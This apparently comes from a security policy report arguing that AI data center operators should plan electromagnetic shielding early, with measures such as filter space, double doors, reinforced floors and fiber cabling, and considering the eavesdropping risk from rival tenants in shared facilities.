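The best argument for shielding a data center early is that shielding is hard to add once the building is finished. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add it on short notice. RAND generally advises organizations to complete one security level before investing in the next, but if an organization must move up several levels within a few years, RAND makes an exception for measures that take a long time to implement. If a company waits until its models need SL5, its halls may already have doors, floors and pipes that are unsuitable for shielding.

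Operators can prepare a building for full shielding without paying for it now. During construction they can leave space for filters and double doors, make the floors strong enough to carry the weight of the shielding, keep red and black lines apart and use metal-free fiber cables. They can also start by shielding one small room for the machines that store and manage encryption keys, though this would not protect keys in use inside the accelerators.

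A company that rents space beside a rival has a stronger reason to shield its racks now, because its neighbor may have years to eavesdrop. If the landlord won't allow filters on the power lines or changes to the pipes, moving the most valuable models to another building may be better than paying for an enclosure that leaks.
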